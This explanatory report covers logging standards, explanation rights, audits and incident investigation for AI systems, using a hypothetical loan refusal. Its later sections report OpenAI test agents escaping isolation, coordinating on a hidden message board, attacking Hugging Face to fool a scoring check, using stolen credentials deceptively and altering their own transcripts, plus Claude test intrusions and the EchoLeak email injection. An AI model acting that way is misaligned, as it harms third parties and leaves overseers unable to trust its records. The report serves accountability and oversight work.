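None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its recitals, this was because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule.

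| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III, such as credit, recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out the requirements and duties for them. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, confirms that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

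Many existing systems will remain exempt even after these dates. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The bank's loan system was running in June 2026, so it could stay outside the rules for years. Adding a new lending policy to its files would hardly count as a design change, though replacing the language model might. This gives the bank a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when the system needs improvement. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

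### The two logging standards

Article 12 is too general for an engineer to build from, and two technical standards are meant to supply the detail.

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page describes ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, which covers common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model (an agreed description of events and how they relate to each other). Organisations are supposed to use it with a risk management system, so what they log should depend on what they think could go wrong. For example, a bank might follow the standard carefully but not log policy versions, because it never considered the risk that its system could retrieve an expired policy.

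The other standard, EN 18229-1, is the first part of a European framework for trustworthy AI. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18229-1*, provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for logging. It mainly addresses providers.

ISO/IEC 24970 and EN 18229-1 overlap, but their scopes suggest different roles. ISO/IEC 24970 gives engineers anywhere a common way to structure logs, while EN 18229-1 is written for the European Act and sets out what providers' logging has to achieve. Because EN 18229-1 isn't specific to any sector, it is unlikely to require a bank's logs to include the version of a lending policy.

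The international standard is further along than EN 18229-1. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) closed on 10 February 2026. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, with a European version at the final-draft stage. EN 18229-1 only reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote, on 28 May 2026. Its publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for credit systems begin. A provider that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The catalogue still lists EN 18229-1 as not harmonised.

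### Explaining the process and explaining the outcome

Some laws also require an explanation, but the kind they require varies. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, distinguished two kinds in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, its 2020 guidance with the Alan Turing Institute. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, for example by testing it for bias and training its staff. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for one result in plain language.

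The bank could give an excellent process-based explanation of the refusal by saying that it tests its system every quarter, that a committee approves each lending policy, and that an officer confirms every recommendation. Even if all of this were true, the applicant would not learn that the system had used version 6 of the policy.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, Article 86 of the AI Act lets people obtain from the deployer of an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't have to be fully automated, so a loan refusal that a loan officer has confirmed is covered.

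BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. "Our system assessed your application and your employment was unstable" would fail this demanding standard. It mentions the system's role and a main element of the decision, but it would not help the applicant challenge the refusal.

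AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published an essay doubting the practical value of the right to an explanation in Article 86, because data protection law already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

The Omnibus has also made it unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a literal reading the right has existed since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes credit systems high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. The later date seems easier to defend, since a right that depends on a classification can hardly take effect before the classification does. Someone who is refused a loan between the two dates can still argue for the earlier one, and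 a court may have to decide. Neither date helps the applicant in the loan case, because the bank refused the loan in June 2026.

### A phone contract in Vienna

The applicant's best legal tool is therefore Article 15 of the GDPR, which is older than the AI Act. It gives people access to the data that organisations hold about them and, for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

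The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain about an automated credit assessment in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and a federal court later found that it had not explained enough. The customer tried to have that judgment enforced, but the city authorities in Vienna refused because they considered that the company had already done its duty. The customer went to court again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell the customer.

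The Court answered that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, because it is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

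By this standard, a link to a model's open weights would be a very poor answer, since it replaces one formula with billions of numbers. The complete trace of application 20417 would not be enough either. The bank would have to use the trace to work out a short, true explanation, perhaps with a counterfactual test.

The duty to explain the logic is certain only for decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the loan case an officer confirmed the recommendation. However, in an earlier case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the Court held in 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case then returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which held in November 2025 that the person concerned was entitled to a fuller explanation of how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

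The applicant could argue that officer 114's approval was equally empty. European data protection authorities have long said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The officer spent forty seconds on the case and didn't open the policy, which looks like a token gesture. But the applicant needs the trace to know about the forty seconds, and the bank can refuse to release it by insisting that an officer made the decision, so a regulator or a court would have to look at the record.

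### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person, a scorecard or a language model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not meet internal standards or that their score was too low is not specific enough.

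The reasons must also be the ones the lender actually used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, said that this applies equally to lenders that use complex algorithms. A lender is not excused because its technology is too complex for it to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The CFPB can withdraw this guidance, but only Congress can abolish the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, including its rules on indirect discrimination, but did not propose changing the notice of reasons.

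The official sample form lists both reasons at issue in the loan case, "temporary or irregular employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". A US bank that ticked the first when the second had decided the case would break the rule. The correct reason would at least tell the applicant which factor to dispute, but it would not reveal the mistake, because the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bank could cite the applicant's debts without mentioning the 35% figure.

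California has gone further for some decisions. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. People can ask for information about the logic that produced an output about them and how the business used that output.

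The regulations apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they set out what counts as human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Officer 114 would probably fail the second requirement, so the bank could not use the officer's confirmation to avoid giving an explanation. This test is clearer than the European rule. However, California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the main federal law on financial privacy, which covers most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan. The regulations will therefore help a rejected job-seeker much more than the loan applicant.

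### What the loan applicant could demand

EU consumer credit law recently added a more useful right. Directive 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 other than mortgages. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data for all or part of a creditworthiness assessment, the consumer can demand human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision.

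Suppose the bank is in the EU and the loan falls within the directive's limits. The applicant's options would then look like this:

| Right | What the bank would owe | Available for the refusal of 9 June 2026? | Would it reveal the expired policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Only if the bank named the 35% limit |
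| Logic involved, under the GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the officer's part was a formality | Probably, if the answer was complete |
| Copy of personal data, under the GDPR | Extracted figures, the 38% ratio and the recommendation | Yes | Perhaps |
| Explanation and review under the credit directive | A clear explanation and a new look at the decision | No, but available for a similar refusal today | Probably, if the reviewer opened the current policy |

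All of these requests go to the bank. The model's developer, the search vendor and the cloud host did not decide on the loan, so the applicant would normally have no claim to an explanation from them.

A complete answer under the GDPR could expose the mistake: "With monthly debts of 1,400 or less, you would probably have received a different recommendation." On an income of 4,000, that implies a limit of 35%, so anyone who knew that the current limit was 40% would see that something was wrong. But if the bank chose to test only a longer employment history, which barely mattered in the earlier counterfactual test, it would still not know what had decided the case.

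The contents of the copy of personal data are less predictable. The 38% ratio is information about the applicant, but the lending policy is not, because it is the same for everyone. A note by the model that 38% exceeds 35% falls somewhere in between. It resembles the material in two older Court of Justice rulings, which reached different results. In 2014 the Court held that the legal analysis in a file on a residence permit was not itself personal data, although it contained some. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data.

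A review may work better than any explanation. A competent employee who checks the application against the policy in force will see that 38% is below 40%, whatever reason the model gave in June. The employee doesn't need to know how the model works, or even that the system retrieved the wrong file. That may be enough for the applicant, but the bank would still have to find out what went wrong to correct the same error in other people's cases.

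### Keeping evidence and deleting data

The trace that would best settle a dispute also records somebody's private life in detail, including payslips, contracts and debts, and perhaps the names of an employer and a spouse. The GDPR allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep them only as long as they need them. The AI Act's amended Article 2 leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise.

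People who favour short storage point out that a bank cannot leak records it has deleted. A company may also be tempted to find new uses for old files, such as training its next model or judging the same person's next application. An AI agent makes these problems worse because it may collect information about other people as it works, and they may never learn that the bank has it.

The argument for longer storage is that deletion can protect whoever made the mistake. A rejected applicant may take months to suspect an error, and if the record is gone by then, they have only a letter giving the wrong reason. Data protection law partly addresses this. The right to have data erased doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data for legal claims. If the bank no longer needs the file but the applicant does, the applicant can require the bank to keep it and stop using it for anything else. US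 law avoids much of the uncertainty by setting a fixed period. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application for 25 months, along with the recorded information they used to evaluate it and the reasons they gave.

The bank can avoid much of the conflict by setting different retention periods for different parts of the trace. Lending policies, standing instructions and model versions contain nothing about the applicant, so the bank can keep them for decades. To show that application 20417 went wrong, it also needs a case number, a date, two amounts (4,000 and 1,520) and a link to version 6 of the policy. It can delete the payslips and scans much sooner.

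The remaining conflict is over replay, which requires the full text the model received. A sensible compromise would be to keep that text until the deadline for complaints has passed, and then reduce the record to the few facts above. The bank would have to tell applicants about the deadline in the refusal letter, or the compromise would mostly benefit the bank.

The bank also has to be able to delete an applicant's papers without breaking the hash chain. Deleting papers held in the chain itself would break it, but the chain stays valid if it contains only their hashes and the bank stores the papers elsewhere. However, a hash of a short fact, such as a monthly income, is easy to reverse by guessing. There are only 20,001 whole-number incomes from 0 to 20,000, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second to find the match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random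 number to each fact before hashing it, and deleting that number together with the fact.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies also object that explanations may reveal valuable methods to competitors. A lender, for example, may have spent years finding out which facts predict repayment. Applicants might also exploit what they learn, for instance by moving a debt to a relative for a month. This worry is most serious in fraud detection, where telling people exactly what raised an alarm helps fraudsters avoid it.

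How much an explanation reveals about a lender's formula depends on what it contains. Suppose a lender calculates a score by multiplying each of 20 facts about an applicant by a secret weight, then adding up the results plus a secret constant. A competitor who obtained exact scores for 21 suitably different applications could solve for all 21 secret numbers. A lender reveals far less if it tells each person only which fact decided their case and roughly what change would have made a difference, and a single rejected applicant would learn almost nothing about the rest of the formula.

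Gaming is also less of a problem when a rule measures what the lender cares about. An applicant who learns that their debts are 120 a month too high may pay some of them off, which makes them a safer borrower. An applicant who hides the debts commits fraud, whether or not the bank has published its limit. Secrecy matters more for facts that only correlate with repayment. If a model favoured people who apply in the morning, everyone who heard about it would do so, and the pattern would stop predicting repayment. But a bank would struggle to defend refusing somebody a loan for applying in the afternoon, so the need for secrecy may be a sign that the rule is bad.

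Austrian law excluded access to information as a rule where it would endanger a trade secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a country cannot settle the matter in advance like this. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. California's regulations are more favorable to companies because they let a business leave trade secrets out of its answer.

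In the loan case, the bank would have a weak claim to secrecy. A debt limit of 35% that expired in March has no commercial value, and the bank can disclose it without revealing how its search program ranks documents or how it words its instructions. The European procedure would matter more if the bank claimed the whole trace was confidential. The judge could then read the trace even if the applicant could not, but might need an expert to notice that version 6 was out of date.

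## What auditors and investigators need

The expert who helps a judge read the bank's trace might be an auditor, who checks a system against a standard, or an investigator, who looks into something that has already gone wrong. Both depend on which records a company kept and how many it lets outsiders see.

### Checking a system and explaining an event

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation of whether something meets standards set in advance. An auditor of the bank's loan system must establish which rules apply, whether the system follows them and how often it doesn't. Auditability means having what this work requires, such as documentation, traceable data and access to logs. It does not require an explainable model, since an auditor can count the refusals that relied on an expired policy without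 knowing how the model processed that policy.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. An investigator has to establish what happened and in what order, what caused it, and what would prevent it from happening again. Checking the system against existing rules may not be enough, because a system can obey every rule and still do harm that nobody foresaw.

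Companies also audit themselves. According to Verma and colleagues, internal audits help developers fix problems before release, but companies rarely share the results, and outsiders don't regard them as independent. External auditors are more credible, but if they start after deployment, any harm may already have spread.

### What each level of access can show

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system. The paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong, because hosts and models may both behave differently when they recognise a test.

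Black-box access could still reveal a lot about the bank. An auditor could submit invented applications with gradually rising debts and see refusals jump just above 35% of income, although the current limit is 40%. But if the search program retrieved the old policy for only one application in fifty, the auditor might not notice the problem. Testing with invented applications also couldn't show what happened to application 20417.

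*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for giving auditors two types of access beyond black-box access. White-box access to a model's weights and internal activity lets them search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, study its computations, and train it further to see which abilities emerge. "Outside-the-box" access covers the system's code, data, documents, internal test results and deployment details. In practice, auditors also need to talk to staff, who know things the documents leave out.

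| Access | What kind of system is this? | What happened in this case? | Why did it come out this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Partly, for behaviour the auditor thinks to test | No | Only if the auditor also has the recorded input |
| Weights and internal activity | In more depth, but for the model only | No | Partly, again with the recorded input |
| Documents, data and staff | Yes, including why the company built it this way | Yes, if the company kept records | Partly; testing a cause also requires running the system |

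One paper sets a minimum and the other explains why that minimum is often not enough, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. For a disputed decision, it is still most useful to have both the trace and the ability to run the system.

Companies worry that giving auditors deeper access will leak secrets. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the company's premises. OpenAI used this arrangement in the summer of 2026, after an incident that tested how well it could trace its own agents.

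### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an AI agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI ran many agents at once and meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

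OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July.

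OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who could have acted on this evidence still didn't know the board existed when they handled a related security problem on 5 July.

OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

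The investigators reconstructed much of what happened by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found out which agent started the main message board, which agents handed out work, and how the attack grew out of a larger effort to cheat on the test. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many news reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers, but the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they were trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

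This finding shows the value of detailed traces. With only a list of the agents' actions, investigators could easily have settled on the wrong motive. OpenAI's summary, published the same day, still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, but these investigators could compare it with thousands of messages and actions.

The investigators also checked how complete their records were. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From the matches, they concluded that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that their records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

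### What the investigators could not find out

The most serious gap was the lack of access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is understandable, but it prevented the investigators from replaying any of the model's decisions. They couldn't test, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked if their instructions hadn't mentioned how answers would be judged.

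The records also had smaller gaps. The transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action, so the investigators had to estimate those times. A large group of agents stopped simultaneously around the start of 12 July, and the investigators never learned why. The agents themselves had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

OpenAI restricted the investigation to seven agreed questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had changed some of the messages, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after the investigated period and after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it.

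In July, METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation, according to The Decoder. Companies would systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and would have the most serious ones investigated in depth. The OpenAI investigation did not cover three topics in METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Those are probably the questions the public most wants answered.

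### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not read all this material in six days. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts contained as much text as 10,000 typical novels. At that length, three investigators each reading the equivalent of a novel a day would need about nine years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

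The AI analysts were also too charitable to the agents they were studying. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The first AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "gotten approval from the board", but this was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

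Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because the model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators could not have done the work without AI in the time they had. In future, they could at least use a model from another developer as well, and plant known examples of misconduct in the material to measure how many the models find.

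### Investigation by consent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the investigators had to paraphrase other passages, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. As a safeguard, the investigators state at the top of the report whether OpenAI removed anything else important to their conclusions. They say it did not, except where the report notes it.

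The investigators acknowledge that they wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions. They think the arrangement set an excellent precedent because OpenAI brought them in while its own investigation was still under way, answered their questions and shared more data when they asked.

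The return visits support this defence. OpenAI originally offered two days and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The larger set allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. Until their last visit, for example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators.

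Critics object that the arrangement depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Common Dreams quotes two of them, Arnold and Llerena, who want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. They want it modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and aircraft operators must preserve the evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that inspectors can get access to AI because they can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property.

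Critics of voluntary access have the better argument about serious incidents. Even an honest investigator has a reason to go easy on a company whose permission they need to return. Requiring companies to cooperate need not make them less candid. US law prevents people who sue for damages after an accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence, so the Board can look for causes without deciding who should pay.

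Airliners carry standard flight recorders, but nobody has settled what the equivalent for an AI agent should record. Investigators can't subpoena a log that a company never kept. They would also need the developer's staff to help them understand the system, just as the NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers to help it understand an aircraft.

### What an investigator should receive

Ezell and colleagues proposed a list of records a year before the Hugging Face incident. They distinguish between what a company should put in its incident report and what it should keep in case an investigator asks:

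| Type of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts without private details | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, with times and identifiers |
| System documents and access | Exact model and system version, published model cards, settings such as temperature | Training and test documentation, a log of changes, and a secure way to rerun the incident |
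| Tools | What each tool was, its version and what it allowed the agent to do | What the agent tried to do with it, what the tool returned, any errors, and its state before and after |

The Hugging Face investigators received much of what the first row lists, but they couldn't rerun the main model. Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents, which a complete activity log should include.

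The framework links these records to three kinds of cause. System factors come from how a company built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools or the information available. "Cognitive errors" are an agent's visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

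All three could apply to the loan refusal. The expired policy was a contextual factor. No software checked its end date, which was a system factor, and the model didn't take the date into account, which was a cognitive error. To address these in turn, the bank could remove the expired policy, add a date check or choose a model that handles dates better. A date check seems the best choice, because it would also catch the next expired policy.

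Public information often lacks the detail needed for this kind of analysis. In 2025 researchers discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract private data by sending a malicious email. Microsoft fixed it, and public notices explained what could happen. But according to Ezell and colleagues, those notices left out the details that would show why the assistant followed the email's instructions. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate.

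Complete logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues recommend deleting them after a default period unless an investigation begins. Companies could keep them longer where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, as with loan systems or agents that help people make financial decisions.

### Sampling and searching

Traces are also useful in routine audits, where nobody has reported a problem yet. Auditors usually can't examine every decision, so they take a sample. Suppose the bank refused 100,000 applications between April and June, and 2% of these refusals used the expired policy because the search program usually retrieved the new one. An auditor picks 150 refusals at random. Each has a 98% chance of being unaffected, so the chance that the sample contains at least one affected refusal is

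1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.048 ≈ 95%

These are good odds, but only if the files record the policy's version. Otherwise the auditor could read all 150 and find nothing wrong.

A sample also gives only a rough idea of how many applicants the error affects. On average, three of the 150 refusals would be affected. An auditor who found exactly three could conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.4% and 6%, or from 400 to almost 6,000 applicants. Rare errors require much larger samples. The auditor would need about 3,000 files to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one refusal in 1,000.

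With searchable traces, the auditor can find all 2,000 refusals after 31 March that used version 6. If the debt limit is the only difference between the two versions, the auditor can then pick out the applicants whose debts were above 35% of income but no more than 40%. The others were within both limits or over both, so the outdated limit should not have changed their result. If 300 applicants remain, running each of their cases 100 times with the current policy would cost about $1,500 at the price assumed for the earlier counterfactual test.

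Auditors who can search decision records still need to sample them, because they have to know what to search for. An auditor might closely read a random sample, find one refusal that used version 6 of a policy after it had expired, and then search for the others.

Even a full search can miss cases if the set of records is incomplete. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the Hugging Face incident and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies. Anthropic later realised that it had overlooked a set of sessions, and these led it to a fourth incident.

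### New York's law on hiring tools

Requiring audits by law doesn't guarantee useful ones. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

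The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but doesn't set a minimum. Such an audit can reveal disparities between groups, but it would probably miss an expired rule that affected all groups equally.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

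The New York State Comptroller's office found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. The city agency responsible had received only two complaints in about two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline to ask about complaints did not reach the right agency.

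Relying on complaints was a weak design, because job-seekers rarely know that software rejected them. A public register of the tools in use would have helped more than stricter audit rules. If employers had to register every tool, including those they considered exempt, the agency could check their reasons for the exemption instead of waiting for complaints.

### Who can demand access now

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require documents from a provider and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

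Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. Fortune (2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. The companies may have a defence, since the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. But that exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a court might have to decide whether it applies to a laboratory test that reached other companies' computers.

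GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, identifies other gaps. EU law doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, and Californian officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during training or internal use, require independent investigations of the most serious incidents, and specify which data AI developers must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. With these, OpenAI would not have needed to ask Hugging Face in July about an attack by its own agents.

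US federal policy is changing quickly but still relies heavily on cooperation. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Federal agencies have also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents.

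Some developers now let evaluators work inside the company. After its own incidents, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation with access to transcripts from outside the period in question. In October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

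These are much better terms than OpenAI offered in July, but they are still voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that US law provide for evaluators inside leading laboratories. Such a law would be most useful if it also protected the evaluators' access when they published unwelcome findings.

None of this gives anyone access to the bank's loan system, because the bank did not develop the model. Under the AI Act, the authorities that supervise high-risk systems will get access to documentation and data, but the high-risk rules don't apply yet and may never cover the bank's existing system. For now, the applicant's best hope of an inspection is probably the data protection authority, which can carry out audits under the GDPR and demand all the personal data and other information it needs.

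### Independence, cost and skills

An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them. Under Local Law 144, employers hire their own auditors, who may want to be hired again the next year. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits and needs companies' cooperation for future work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding. This removes the most obvious conflicts, but the company still chooses the evaluator. Having a regulator choose the auditor and charge the company would be safer.

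Cost is a weak objection in the loan case. If an auditor takes half an hour per file, 150 files take 75 hours and cost about $11,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. The Hugging Face investigation used credits worth about 36 times as much in six days, not counting the investigators' time. Spending that much makes sense only after a serious incident, so regulators need a clear threshold for starting a full investigation.

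Finding suitable auditors may be harder than finding the money to pay them. Verma and colleagues point out that AI auditing lacks the established tools, measures and expertise of financial auditing, and that developers often treat documentation as optional. Few people understand all three of language models, computer security and the field in which a company uses the models. For the bank, knowledge of lending may be the most important of these. A lending specialist could see from the trace that the 35% limit was out of date, while an expert on language models might study the model for days without checking the policy's date.
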